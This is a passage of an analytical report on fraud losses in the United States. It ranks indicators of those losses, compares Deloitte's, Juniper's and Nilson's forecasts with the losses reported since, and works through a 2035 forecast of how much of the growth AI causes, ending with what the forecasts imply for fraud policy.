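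Wallet data can show how scammers respond to individual government actions, which annual totals can't. Griffin and Mei plotted weekly flows around six dates when Asian authorities banned cryptocurrency, raided scam operations or made arrests. Deposits at one exchange fell after China's ban in 2021, but scammers carried on after most of the later actions. Late reporting can't explain why the flows persisted, because it makes recent flows look smaller than they are.

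### Large losses, frozen transfers and surveys

The FTC attributes the rise in reported losses largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more. Among people aged 60 and over, that number more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. The FTC has no commercial interest in the count, which covers the cases that add most to total losses.

The FTC's count doesn't lead actual losses, because it includes only people who have already paid. The FTC didn't publish the 2024 count until December 2025, and its March 2026 testimony didn't include one for 2025. A count released during the year, as the trends on the FTC's online dashboards are, would at least give early notice of the annual total.

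The FTC added 70 data sources to Consumer Sentinel in 2025, so some of the latest rise in large losses may come from better data collection.

The FBI's recovery data cover recent thefts, because banks can freeze a transfer only if the victim acts quickly. Banks froze 58% of the money at stake in 2025, but only 50% for victims aged 60 and over (own calculation from FBI figures).

The money at stake in recovery cases nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, as did total losses reported to IC3. This match is limited evidence that recovery data track losses, because the 2025 cases included more account takeovers, and a single takeover can involve 50 or more transfers. Recovery data also provide little information about cryptocurrency, and the FBI publishes them only once a year, with its other IC3 data. A bank can see its own recall requests the same day, so the measure is probably more useful inside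 a bank than in a national forecast.

Victim surveys include people who never complained, so they can reveal a change in the reporting rate that would distort the other measures. Commercial surveys, such as those by TransUnion and Sumsub, which both sell fraud prevention, are a poor way to detect such a change. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) found that 26% of consumers had lost money to digital fraud in the past year, whereas 52% of the users Sumsub surveyed said they had been victims of fraud. Sumsub questioned about 1,200 people, which gives a random error of about three points, so the gap must come mainly from different questions and different respondents.

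A large official survey isn't meant to sell anything, but it takes much longer. The Consumer Federation of America's 2026 estimate still depended on a survey from 2017. Even a survey of that size, about 50,000 adults, would measure the largest losses poorly. If one adult in 10,000 loses more than $100,000 in a year, the survey would include about five such people, and could easily include three or eight by chance.

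### The ranking

None of the nine measures has a known record of predicting later losses, so none passes all five tests. The ranking therefore uses the other four tests and the rough comparisons above. Large losses rank above wallet payments, even though wallet payments come earlier, because revisions of 20% to 90% to wallet payment totals can hide or reverse a normal year's growth.

| Rank | Indicator | Latest value | Publication lag | Reason for the rank |
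|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People losing over $100,000 | 5,125 aged 60 and over in 2024 | 11 months | Official, and covers most of the money; arrives after the loss |
| 2 | Payments to scam wallets | $14 billion to $17 billion worldwide in 2025 (Chainalysis) | About two weeks, then revisions for a year or more | Earliest measure of money; recent months are too low, and most publishers sell tracing |
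| 3 | FBI recovery data | $1.16 billion at stake in 2025, 58% frozen | Three months after year-end | Official, and covers fresh thefts; the mix of cases changed, and it misses most cryptocurrency |
| 4 | Victim surveys | 26% lost money (TransUnion); 52% were victims (Sumsub) | Three months for Sumsub; years for official surveys | Can check the reporting rate; can't measure large losses well |
| 5 | Complaints that mention AI | $893 million in 2025 | Three months after year-end | Official, and measures money; one year of data, and depends on victims noticing |
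| 6 | Offers on criminal markets | 54 out of 100 on TRM Labs' index, August 2026 | Irregular | Could move early; no link to dollars, and sellers design the measures |
| 7 | Phishing complaints | 191,561 in 2025 | Three months after year-end | Official, but counts volume; fell 36% in two years while losses rose 67% |
| 8 | Unwanted-call complaints | About 2.6 million in fiscal year 2025 | Under six months | Official, but follows one channel; nearly halved while reported losses more than doubled |
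| 9 | Deepfake counts from identity-check companies | One every three minutes, up 165% (Entrust) | Under two months | Small base, inconsistent counts and a sales motive; rose in Singapore while losses fell |

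## How published forecasts compare with the losses since reported

Several organisations have published forecasts of fraud losses that name a sum and a year, so anyone can check them. The most quoted comes from Deloitte, a Big Four accounting firm that also sells fraud advice to banks. In a May 2024 article on AI and banking fraud, Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

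### How Deloitte made the forecast

Deloitte gave each of the 26 crime types in the FBI's annual IC3 report a "generative AI fraud risk" score, drawing on past trends and its own fraud and risk specialists. It then assigned each type a growth rate up to 2027 under three scenarios for criminals' adoption of generative AI (conservative, base and aggressive).

Satish Lalchand, one of its four authors, explained the forecast to Quartz by saying that AI lets criminals copy a bank's website quickly, write more convincing emails and mimic local accents, all across thousands of messages and calls. Deloitte also cited a 700% rise in deepfake incidents at financial technology firms in 2023, although such counts have been poor guides to losses.

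Deloitte's published note on its method is one paragraph long. It doesn't give the scores or the growth rates, or explain how a score becomes a growth rate. It gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and none of the scenarios describes losses without AI. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the forecast or work out how much of the growth Deloitte attributes to AI. The closest indication is the gap between the highest and lowest scenarios, but even the lowest assumes that criminals adopt some AI.

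The $40 billion is the aggressive scenario, the highest of the three. The article's text doesn't name the scenario, but press coverage gives lower figures for the other two. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* gives about $22 billion for the conservative scenario, and Richardson (2024), in *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts*, gives $30 billion for the base case. A later Deloitte brochure on digital fraud repeats the $40 billion without naming a scenario.

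Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year doesn't quite fit its totals either. Four years of growth at that rate would turn $12.3 billion into $37 billion, and reaching $40 billion would take 34% a year (own calculations). Deloitte may have rounded up the total, or calculated the rate from figures it didn't publish.

### What the $40 billion counts

Deloitte's forecast covers nearly all losses reported to IC3, whether or not AI played a part. In the FBI's latest tables, 2023 losses for the 26 crime types, which include ransomware, data breaches and threats of violence, add up to $12.35 billion (own calculation). This matches Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion. If that figure counted only AI losses, practically all internet crime losses reported in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, would have involved AI.

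Many people nevertheless quote the forecast as the cost of AI. Richardson described the base case as fraud "from generative AI" rising from $12.3 billion to $30 billion. American banks often don't refund authorised payments, so victims lose much of this money from their own savings, but Tech Brew's headline *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* attributed the losses to banks, and Quartz called them "banking losses".

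Later versions left out more of the detail. The headline of Inversor Latam's *Las pérdidas por fraude habilitado por GenAI aumentarían a US$40.000 millones* (2026) gives $40 billion as losses from AI-enabled fraud and mentions no country. Deloitte also estimated that "generative AI email fraud" could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario. Watson's *AI-powered fraud could cost firms USD $11.5 billion by 2027* (2025) reported that figure as global and left out the scenario. Deloitte's own wording makes the main mistake easy, since a reader can take losses that AI "could enable" for losses that AI causes.

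### The forecast against the results

The table compares projected losses in the three scenarios, assuming a constant growth rate in each, with the losses victims have since reported (own calculations, in billions of dollars).

| Year | Conservative | Base | Aggressive | Reported, IC3 crime types added up | Reported, IC3 headline total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
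| 2024 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 16.6 |
| 2025 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| 2026 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 29.8 | – | – |
| 2027 | 22 | 30 | 40 | – | – |

The fifth column gives the fairest comparison, because Deloitte built its forecast from the crime types. By that measure, losses in 2025 were 6% above the base path and 8% below the aggressive one. The headline total of $20.9 billion is also close to the $21.4 billion that Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32% would produce.

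Reaching $40 billion in 2027 from the 2025 total, though, would take growth of about 38% a year, well above the 26% recorded in 2025. At 26% a year, losses would reach about $33 billion. The base case requires growth of only 20% a year (own calculations). The FBI will probably publish the 2027 total in spring 2028, and a figure between $30 billion and $40 billion currently looks more likely than $40 billion itself.

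The forecast for email fraud has been much less accurate so far. Reported losses from all business email compromise (BEC), with or without AI, were $3.05 billion in 2025, just 3% more than in 2023. Steady growth from the 2023 figure to $11.5 billion in 2027 would have put losses at about $5.8 billion in 2025. BEC losses would now have to grow 94% a year to reach the forecast, and they last grew nearly that fast in 2018 (own calculations). Deloitte doesn't define email fraud, but adding all of IC3's phishing losses to BEC would raise the 2025 figure only to $3.3 billion.

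### Why the total doesn't confirm the AI explanation

The total is close to the forecast partly because one error offset another. If "email fraud" means BEC, Deloitte's aggressive scenario leaves $28.5 billion for all other crimes in 2027. That implies about $16.4 billion in 2025, when victims reported $17.2 billion. Losses from other crimes therefore grew slightly faster than in this scenario, Deloitte's most extreme, while BEC losses fell almost 50% short of it (own calculations). Deloitte named BEC as a type of fraud that may be especially vulnerable to generative AI, but so far it has been one of the slowest to grow.

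A forecast that ignored AI could also have come close. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2023, largely because of cryptocurrency investment scams that were already growing rapidly before ChatGPT's release. Assuming the same percentage growth over the next two years would have given $22.6 billion for 2025, 8% too high. Deloitte's aggressive path was 9% too high and its base path 5% too low (own calculations). With so few years to compare, these differences are too small to show that scoring crimes for AI risk improved the forecast.

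AI probably caused some of the growth. The central estimate given earlier was about $2 billion of AI-caused losses in 2025, while losses across the FBI's crime types have grown by $7.9 billion since 2023. Even if AI had caused no losses in 2023, it would account for only about a quarter of the increase (own calculation).

*Unintentional Consequences* (2025) looked for AI's effect in crime figures by comparing reported cybercrime before and after the first public release of a generative AI model. Reported cases jumped immediately and then declined slightly, though the decline was not statistically significant. Reports of cryptocurrency scams also rose significantly. The paper suggests that people may have become warier after the initial spike. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from other changes at the time, such as the collapse in cryptocurrency prices during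 2022. The study also counted reports, not money lost, so it can't show whether AI raised losses.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) starts instead from the rise in investment fraud. The paper says AI use in these complaints probably also grew between 2024 and 2025. That is plausible, but the FBI's totals can't confirm it because there are no AI figures for 2024. The paper also notes that the FBI associates cryptocurrency investment fraud, which accounted for $7.28 billion of losses in 2025, with synthetic media. Counting all of those losses as AI-related would give more than 11 times the $632 million in investment losses that the FBI labelled that way (own calculation).

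### Deloitte's forecast for authorised payments

In 2025 Deloitte published a forecast of authorised push payment (APP) fraud in the United States. Deloitte used Consumer Sentinel data instead of IC3 data, and counted only the 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories that it judged most vulnerable to APP fraud. It estimated losses of $8.3 billion in 2024 and predicted losses in 2028 of $14.9 billion in its baseline scenario and $18.2 billion in an aggressive scenario, where AI-driven fraud outpaces defences. Like the 2024 forecast, this one covers reported losses, and Deloitte acknowledges that the true amount may be higher.

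The baseline in Deloitte's newer forecast implies growth of 16% a year and the aggressive scenario 22%, well below the 25% and 34% in the equivalent scenarios of the 2024 forecast (own calculations). The two forecasts use different databases, but Deloitte published the one with slower growth after another year of improvement in AI.

So far the newer forecast looks too low. Deloitte's baseline path reaches $9.6 billion in 2025 and its aggressive path $10.1 billion. Consumer Sentinel's total rose 24–27% that year, depending on which 2024 figure is the starting point. If the 20 categories grew at the same pace, their losses were $10.3 billion to $10.5 billion (own calculations). They may well have grown faster, because investment scams make up more than half of Deloitte's total and Sentinel's losses from them rose about 39%. However, the FTC added 70 data sources in 2025, which probably inflated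 the growth. This comparison also covers only one year, and growth of about 13% a year after 2025 would still bring losses to the baseline figure for 2028.

ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, published a much lower forecast with the data company GlobalData in November 2024. According to a reference in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, it put total APP losses across the United States, Britain, India, Brazil, Australia and the United Arab Emirates at $7.6 billion by 2028. The Paypers gives the American part as $3.083 million, surely a misprint for billion. The corrected figure is about a fifth of Deloitte's baseline for the same country and year. ACI counts only losses through real-time payment systems, which leaves out cryptocurrency and ordinary wire transfers, so both forecasts could be right. ACI's figure is hard to check because the FBI's and FTC's headline totals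 don't separate out real-time payments.

### Forecasts that are hard to check

Some forecasts are ambiguous. In its financial services predictions for 2023, Deloitte expected synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals invent a customer from stolen and made-up details, to generate "at least $25 billion in losses by 2030". This could mean losses in 2030 alone or the total over several years.

Experian, a credit-checking company that sells fraud prevention, publishes an annual forecast of fraud trends. Its list for 2026 included cloned websites, attacks through smart home devices, and emotionally skilled bots that run romance scams on their own (Fortune, 2026). The list can help a bank decide what to look for, but it has no loss estimate to compare with later losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* can't be compared with losses either, because it gives experts' views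 on how much fraud matters among AI risks, which don't translate into dollars.

Juniper Research, which sells market studies to companies in the fraud prevention business, publishes dollar forecasts of merchants' worldwide losses to online payment fraud, including fraud in money transfers and banking. According to a listing by GII, a reseller of market research, Juniper put these losses at $38 billion in 2023 and $91 billion in 2028, with a total of $362 billion over the six years. A year earlier, Help Net Security's *Online payment fraud losses to exceed $343 billion* reported Juniper's total for 2023 to 2027. Taking 2028 out of the newer forecast leaves $271 billion for those five years, so Juniper appears to have cut its forecast by about a fifth within a year (own calculation). It may have changed its definition, but a buyer of the first forecast would have planned for far larger losses.

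The six-year total can also be mistaken for an annual figure. Mastercard's *$362 billion in fraud* describes losses that will "reach" $362 billion by 2028, which is four times Juniper's forecast for that year alone.

### The record of card fraud forecasts

The Nilson Report, a trade publication that has covered the card industry since the 1970s, has the longest record. It surveys more than 2,000 financial institutions and other payment businesses. Its figures cover worldwide fraud losses of card issuers, merchants and card payment processors, so they leave out most losses from investment scams and fraudulent bank transfers.

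The Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $21.84 Billion in 2015* predicted losses of $31.67 billion for 2020. The Nilson Report (2021) later put actual losses at $28.58 billion. The forecast was therefore 11% too high, and it overstated the increase since 2015 by nearly half (own calculations). The pandemic changed how people shopped in 2020, which may explain part of the error.

Nilson has since lowered its forecasts for later years. Its December 2021 issue forecast losses of $49.32 billion for 2030, according to the trade news site Payments Dive. Its next annual forecast, also reported by Payments Dive, was $47.22 billion for 2031, a lower figure for a later year. The Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) forecasts $41.06 billion for 2030, 17% below the first forecast.

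About three-fifths of that cut comes from lower expected card spending, and the rest from a drop in the expected fraud rate from 6.2 to 5.8 cents per $100 spent (own calculations). Losses in 2024 were $33.41 billion, down 1.2% from the year before. Nilson now expects them to grow about 3.5% a year to 2030, more slowly than in any of Deloitte's scenarios for American fraud. David Robertson, Nilson's publisher, credits AI with giving the card industry the best fraud-fighting models it has ever had.

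## A ten-year forecast worked step by step

Deloitte published too little for outsiders to rebuild its forecast. Others can rebuild a forecast only if it shows every assumption, including those that are little more than guesses. The forecast below predicts the total losses that victims report to IC3 for calendar year 2035, starting from $20.877 billion in 2025. It uses the FBI's headline total because only that total goes back far enough to test the method, although cyber-enabled fraud is the better measure of fraud.

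The median forecast is about $59 billion, with an 80% range of $20 billion to $200 billion. AI causes about $23 billion of the losses in the median forecast. All projections in this section are our own calculations, based mostly on FBI figures.

### Step one: extend the total

IC3's total rose 26% in 2025. The table shows where four simple rules would take it by 2035.

| Rule | Reported losses in 2035, $ billion |
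|---|---|
| Growth stays at 26% a year | 211 |
| Losses rise by the same $4.3 billion every year | 64 |
| Growth starts at 26% and shrinks by about a fifth each year | 48 |
| Growth drops to 6% a year, as it did for business email compromise (BEC) after 2021 | 37 |

The rule in which growth shrinks is called a damped trend. Its formula is:

losses after n years = latest losses × (1 + g)^(φ + φ² + … + φⁿ)

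Here g is the latest growth rate and φ (phi) is the damping factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the growth carries over from one year to the next. If φ is 0.8 and n is 10, the exponent is 3.57 instead of 10, and $20.877 billion × 1.26^3.57 is about $48 billion. Growth is 20% in 2026 and only 2.5% in 2035, roughly the rate of inflation. Losses would never pass $53 billion, however long the forecast ran. A cruder version that cuts the percentage growth rate by a fifth each year gives $50 billion.

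Damping began as a correction to straight-line forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, used this formula:

forecast m periods ahead = S + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) × T

S is the current level and T is the current increase per period. The forecast is a straight line if φ is 1 and flat if φ is 0. If φ is above 1, the increases grow exponentially, which Gardner and McKenzie call "probably a dangerous option in an automatic forecasting model". *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (2003) covers the version for percentage growth, which suits fraud losses better.

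Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and population series from the first M competition, a comparison of forecasting methods by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues. They hid the last observations of each series, forecast them and measured the errors. One period ahead, the average error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% with a straight line. Straight lines typically overshot at long range, and eighteen periods ahead the average error was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without.

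Other forecasters reached the same view. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, report that the method did well in many studies over twenty years. *Why the damped trend works* cites a 2008 review that treats the damped trend as the benchmark for other methods to beat. The textbook chapter *Trend methods* warns that forecasts with a constant trend tend to be too high, especially over long periods.

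The evidence for damping is weaker for a ten-year forecast of yearly data. The 1985 test forecast yearly series at most six years ahead. In a subset with 20 yearly series, most had a strong trend, the fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and damping barely changed the accuracy. The test also compared damping with a straight line, which would put IC3 losses at $64 billion. Even straight lines overshoot, so the test gives good reason to distrust the $211 billion forecast, but only mild reason to prefer the damped forecast of $48 billion over the straight-line forecast of $64 billion.

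The value of 0.8 for φ comes from IC3's recent record. Losses grew 64% in 2021, and a φ of 0.78 takes the total from its 2021 level to its 2025 level. Starting from 2022 instead gives 0.76. Growth in BEC losses faded faster, with a φ of about 0.65 from 2019 onwards. These series are short, so 0.8 is a judgement with some support from the data.

### Testing the rules on the past

The FBI gives the total losses reported to IC3 for 2001, 2005, 2010, 2015 and every year since 2020. The table shows two of the rules applied at four points in that history, using the average growth over the preceding years (one year for 2021).

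| Forecast made from | Growth before, per year | Year forecast | Constant growth, $ billion | Damped trend, $ billion | Reported, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 79% | 2015 | 62 | 1.5 | about 1 |
| 2010 | about 40% | 2020 | about 30 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 2015 | about 0% | 2025 | about 1 | about 1 | 20.9 |
| 2021 | 64% | 2025 | 50 | 22 | 20.9 |

Constant-growth forecasts failed every time. Damped-trend forecasts starting from 2005, 2010 and 2021 came reasonably close, but the 2021 row is a weak test because data from the same years helped determine φ.

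Both rules fail badly when forecasting from 2015. Losses had been about $1 billion in both 2010 and 2015, so extending the trend would have given about $1 billion for 2025, but losses rose nearly twentyfold. Nothing in the total pointed to this rise, because the cryptocurrency investment scams that caused much of it were still too small in 2015 to affect the total.

Three ten-year tests, two of which overlap with the third, can't show how often such a miss occurs, but their errors were lopsided. The damped trend's worst overestimate was about 50%, and its worst underestimate was by a factor of about 20. The range for 2035 should therefore extend further above the central figure than past fraud waves alone would suggest.

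The top of the trend's range is a judgement, and the forecast sets it at about three times the central value. Another twentyfold rise would put reported losses above $400 billion, which households could hardly sustain, as the income figures below show. Growth from $21 billion would also be harder than growth from $1 billion was, because part of the earlier growth came from people starting to report new kinds of fraud to IC3.

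### Step two: split the total

A single growth rate hides large differences between types of fraud, so the table divides IC3's losses into four groups. "Impersonation" combines tech support and government impersonation scams, and "all other losses" covers the rest of the headline total, including data breaches and romance scams.

| Group | Losses in 2025, $ billion | Growth in 2025 | 2035 low, $ billion | 2035 central, $ billion | 2035 high, $ billion |
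|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 8.6 | 32% | 8.6 | 23.1 | 57 |
| BEC | 3.0 | 10% | 3.0 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Impersonation | 2.9 | 57% | 2.9 | 14.6 | 32 |
| All other losses | 6.2 | 16% | 6.2 | 10.6 | 25 |
| Total | 20.9 | 26% | 20.9 | 52.6 | 122 |

The low column assumes that losses will not grow in current dollars for ten years. There is a precedent in British card fraud, where losses were lower in 2011 than at the end of the boom in 2001.

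The central column applies the damped trend, with φ at 0.8, to each group's own growth in 2025.

The high column is based on loss growth in the 13 crime types that the FBI tracked from 2015 to 2025. Investment scams grow 6.6-fold, like the median type. Impersonation grows 11-fold and other losses grow 4-fold, matching the fastest and slowest of the middle seven types. Investment scams get a smaller multiple than impersonation because they start from a much larger base. BEC grows 10% a year throughout, close to its average since 2019.

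Splitting the total raises the central figure from $48 billion to about $53 billion, because the fastest-growing groups make up more of the total each year. The impersonation number is the weakest because it depends on a single exceptional year, in which complaints about government impersonation almost doubled. If impersonation losses grew at the same rate as investment losses, the central total would be $46 billion.

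If all four groups hit their high values together, losses would be $122 billion. The 2015 test justifies raising that to $160 billion, and the range for the trend becomes $21 billion to $160 billion.

### Step three: add AI without counting it twice

The Consumer Federation of America's July 2026 release counts AI-enabled fraud twice. It says this fraud "added another" $6.3 billion to the group's estimate of actual losses, but those losses were already in the total because the FBI's AI label overlaps with the crime types. A forecaster who adds an AI line on top of the trend makes the same mistake, because the growth from 2023 to 2025 already includes whatever AI contributed.

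The correction uses the earlier formula for the ratio of total losses to what they would be without AI, 1 + u(m − 1) + am. Here u is the share of scams using AI, m is how many times as much each one takes as a scam without AI, and a is the number of extra scams that AI makes worthwhile, as a share of the original number.

| Case | u | m | a | Losses as a multiple of losses without AI | AI-linked share | AI-caused share |
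|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, central | 43% | 1.3 | 0 | 1.13 | 50% | 12% |
| 2035, low | 95% | 1.3 | 0 | 1.29 | 96% | 22% |
| 2035, central | 95% | 1.5 | 10% | 1.63 | 97% | 38% |
| 2035, high | 95% | 2.0 | 30% | 2.55 | 98% | 61% |

Some evidence supports the adoption values, since every compound worker whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI already used a chatbot. The 2035 values for m and a are assumptions.

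In the central case, AI's multiple rises from 1.13 to 1.63, which raises losses by 44% over the decade. The trend already includes part of that increase. If AI-caused losses went from almost nothing in 2022 to 12% of the total in 2025, AI added about 4% a year to losses. The damped trend carries that 4% forward with the same exponent of 3.57, so it already includes an AI-driven rise of about 16% by 2035. Dividing 1.44 by 1.16 gives 1.24, so AI adds 24% to the trend's 2035 losses.

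In the low case, AI spreads to nearly every scam but helps each one no more than it does now. The factor is almost exactly 1 because the trend already includes that effect. The high case gives a factor of 1.95.

### Step four: adjust for defences, reporting and inflation

Past fraud waves slowed partly because banks and companies strengthened their defences, so a damped trend already includes an ordinary response. Only a stronger response than usual should lower the forecast further.

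Current American measures are small compared with the losses. The FBI estimates that warning people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams saved them about $226 million in 2025, equal to 3% of that year's losses to such scams. The central case assumes that new measures cut losses in 2035 by 10%, about half the fall that Frontier Economics measured in Britain after banks had to refund victims. Half seems about right because the United States has no such rule and some British fraud moved to payments the rule didn't cover. The low case assumes a 40% cut, somewhat more than Australia's fall of 30% in three years. The high case assumes no reduction from new measures.

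Reporting could move the total in either direction. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the FTC's latest estimate of actual losses among people aged 60 and over as $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. A year earlier the range was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, so the top has gone from about eight times the bottom to about nine times. The FTC acknowledges that the scale of underreporting "is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

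People in that age group reported $7.7 billion to IC3 in 2025, which is between 6% and 58% of the FTC's estimate. The reporting rate is so uncertain that it could change by a quarter or a third over ten years without anyone being sure it had. The forecast therefore multiplies losses by 1 in the central case, 0.75 in the low case and 1.33 in the high case.

The forecast needs no separate inflation factor, because the growth rates come from losses in current dollars and already include inflation. Dividing a forecast by 1.28 converts it to 2025 dollars, assuming inflation of 2.5% a year, as before.

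### Step five: combine the ranges

The table collects the assumptions. Each low and high value is meant to leave a one-in-ten chance of something more extreme on that side.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, $ billion | 21 | 53 | 160 |
| AI beyond the trend | 1.0 | 1.24 | 1.95 |
| Defences beyond the trend | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reporting | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.33 |

Multiplying the central values gives the median: 53 × 1.24 × 0.9 × 1.0 is about $59 billion.

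Multiplying all the high values would give far too wide a range, because it is unlikely that everything goes wrong at once. If the factors vary independently, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined factor = e^√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²)

Each f is the high value divided by the central value, or the central value divided by the low one. For the top of the range, the ratios are 3.0, 1.57, 1.11 and 1.33, which combine to 3.4. Multiplying $59 billion by 3.4 gives about $200 billion. For the bottom, the ratios are 2.5, 1.24, 1.5 and 1.33, which combine to 2.9. Dividing $59 billion by 2.9 gives about $20 billion.

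The formula is exact if the factors are independent and each one's logarithm follows a bell curve. Here it is an approximation, partly because the factors' ranges are lopsided, although the AI range is skewed upwards and the defences range downwards, so the two roughly cancel. The factors are also not fully independent. A surge in AI scams would probably provoke stronger defences, which narrows the forecast range, but it would also bring publicity and more complaints, which widens it.

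| Forecast for 2035, $ billion | Low end of 80% range | Median | High end of 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses, 2035 dollars | 20 | 59 | 200 |
| Reported losses, 2025 dollars | 16 | 46 | 156 |
| AI-linked part, 2035 dollars | 19 | 57 | 195 |
| AI-caused part, 2035 dollars | 6 | 23 | 100 |

The median implies average growth of 11% a year, less than half the 2025 rate. There is about a one in ten chance that reported losses are no higher in 2035 than in 2025, and about a one in ten chance that growth is near or above 26% a year for the whole decade.

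AI-linked losses are nearly the whole total because almost every scammer will probably use AI for something, if only translation. By 2035 the AI-linked figure will therefore be a poor measure of AI's effect. The AI-caused figure is a better measure but far less certain, since it depends on m and a as well as on the total. In the median case, victims would report about $36 billion in losses in a world without AI.

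### Could households lose that much?

The high end of the forecast needs a check against how much money Americans have to lose. It is $156 billion of reported losses in 2025 dollars, which the Consumer Federation of America's multiplier for unreported losses would raise to about $1.1 trillion a year. The federation estimates that the average household lost $1,009 in 2025. The same method gives about $2,200 per household for the median forecast and $7,500 for the high end.

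American households had roughly $22 trillion in income after tax in 2025 and a net worth of more than $170 trillion. Losses of $1.1 trillion would be about 5% of that income, or about as much as households normally save in a year. They would be less than 1% of wealth, which is the more relevant limit for investment scams because those mostly take savings. Older people are the most exposed. Novak notes that baby boomers hold about 51% of the country's wealth, and people aged 60 and over accounted for 37% of the losses reported to IC3 in 2025.

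So the high end is extreme but possible, and it is more plausible if victims report a larger share of their losses. If they reported half of the money lost, actual losses would be about $310 billion, or 1.4% of income.

Much higher figures fail the check. A second twentyfold rise would mean actual losses of about $2.3 trillion in 2025 dollars, or a tenth of all after-tax income. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions estimates of today's losses of more than $500 billion a year, 24 times IC3's total. Applying that ratio to the high end would give $3.7 trillion, about a sixth of after-tax income. If those estimates are right, reported losses can reach $200 billion only if the reporting rate rises a great deal.

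The number of victims is another check on the high case, which put losses from investment scams alone at $57 billion. If the average loss of about $118,500 rises with inflation, losses that large would take about 375,000 complaints a year, up from 73,000 in 2025. That is roughly one household in 400 every year, counting only victims who complain.

### If AI agents run whole scams

The central case assumes that AI remains mostly a tool for human scammers, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could replace those workers. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had not seen this happen by 2025. But the FBI already describes investment scammers using AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. An agent that also decides when to ask for money would need few further abilities.

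Suppose that by 2035 every scam uses AI, each takes twice as much money as it would without AI, and agents double the number of scams. The formula then gives losses four times as high as they would be without AI. After removing the part of this increase already in the trend, reported losses reach about $145 billion, and AI causes 75% of them.

That is probably too high, because agents would mostly add victims whom human workers had not considered worth the time. If each extra scam took half as much money as the others, the result would be about $109 billion. Both figures fall inside the 80% range, although neither is close to the median.

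The formula becomes unreliable under more extreme assumptions. Ten extra scams for every existing one, at today's average takings per scam, would give $400 billion, but agents remove only the limit on labour. Unless laundering also became much cheaper, losses would grow much less than the number of scam conversations.

Faster AI progress would affect when losses rise more than how high they are in 2035. Gangs can switch tools quickly, so most of the increase could come within two or three years. If it came in 2028 instead of 2033, losses in 2035 might be about the same, but victims would have had five more years of high losses. Defenders would also get better tools and have longer to adapt before 2035. A forecast for 2035 alone would miss this difference, so budgets should also account for the years in between.

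### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The median forecast is $59 billion.

| Assumption | Values tried | Forecast for 2035, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Trend as a whole | $21 billion or $160 billion | 23 or 179 |
| Damping factor φ alone | 0.7 or 0.9 | 43 or 106 |
| AI beyond the trend | 1.0 or 1.95 | 48 or 93 |
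| Reporting | 0.75 or 1.33 | 44 or 79 |
| Defences beyond the trend | 0.6 or 1.0 | 39 or 66 |

The forecast depends most on the trend, and especially on its damping factor, φ. Raising φ from 0.7 to 0.9 more than doubles the forecast, a larger effect than moving AI from its low case to its high case. How long the present boom lasts is therefore a bigger source of uncertainty than how much AI adds to it, although AI could itself prolong the boom.

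The ranking is different for AI-caused losses, where m and a matter almost as much as the trend. No published data series measures either one.

New data will narrow the estimate of φ only slowly. Applied to IC3's total, values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 predict losses of $24.5 billion, $25.1 billion and $25.7 billion for 2026, and one large case could obscure differences that small. The predictions for 2030 are further apart, at $33 billion, $39 billion and $49 billion, but the FBI probably won't publish that year's total until the spring of 2031.

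## What the forecasts imply for the urgency of policy

Many policy decisions don't depend on where losses fall within the forecast range of $20 billion to $200 billion. A measure that cut all losses reported to IC3 by 20%, about the fall Frontier Economics measured in Britain, would save victims $4.2 billion a year at the 2025 level (own calculation). If that saving justifies the measure's cost now, it will still do so whatever growth follows.

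The forecast matters more when today's losses don't clearly justify a measure's cost. Suppose a rule that held suspicious payments for a day cut reported losses by 20% but cost banks and honest customers $6 billion a year. It would break even once reported losses reached $30 billion. If losses grew steadily towards the forecast's 2035 figures, they would reach that level in 2027 on the high path, in 2029 on the median path and never on the low path (own calculations).

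The size of today's losses matters more for this decision than their growth. If actual losses, including unreported ones, are $45 billion to $140 billion a year, a 20% cut would save $9 billion to $28 billion a year, and the rule would pay for itself immediately.

### The cost of a two-year delay

The table shows how much the same 20% cut would save victims if it started in 2027, and how much less it would save them if it started in 2029 (own calculations, again assuming steady growth).

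| Reported losses in 2035 | Saved from 2027 to 2035 | Cost of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (low) | $37 billion | $8 billion |
| $59 billion (median) | $73 billion | $11 billion |
| $200 billion (high) | $172 billion | $15 billion |

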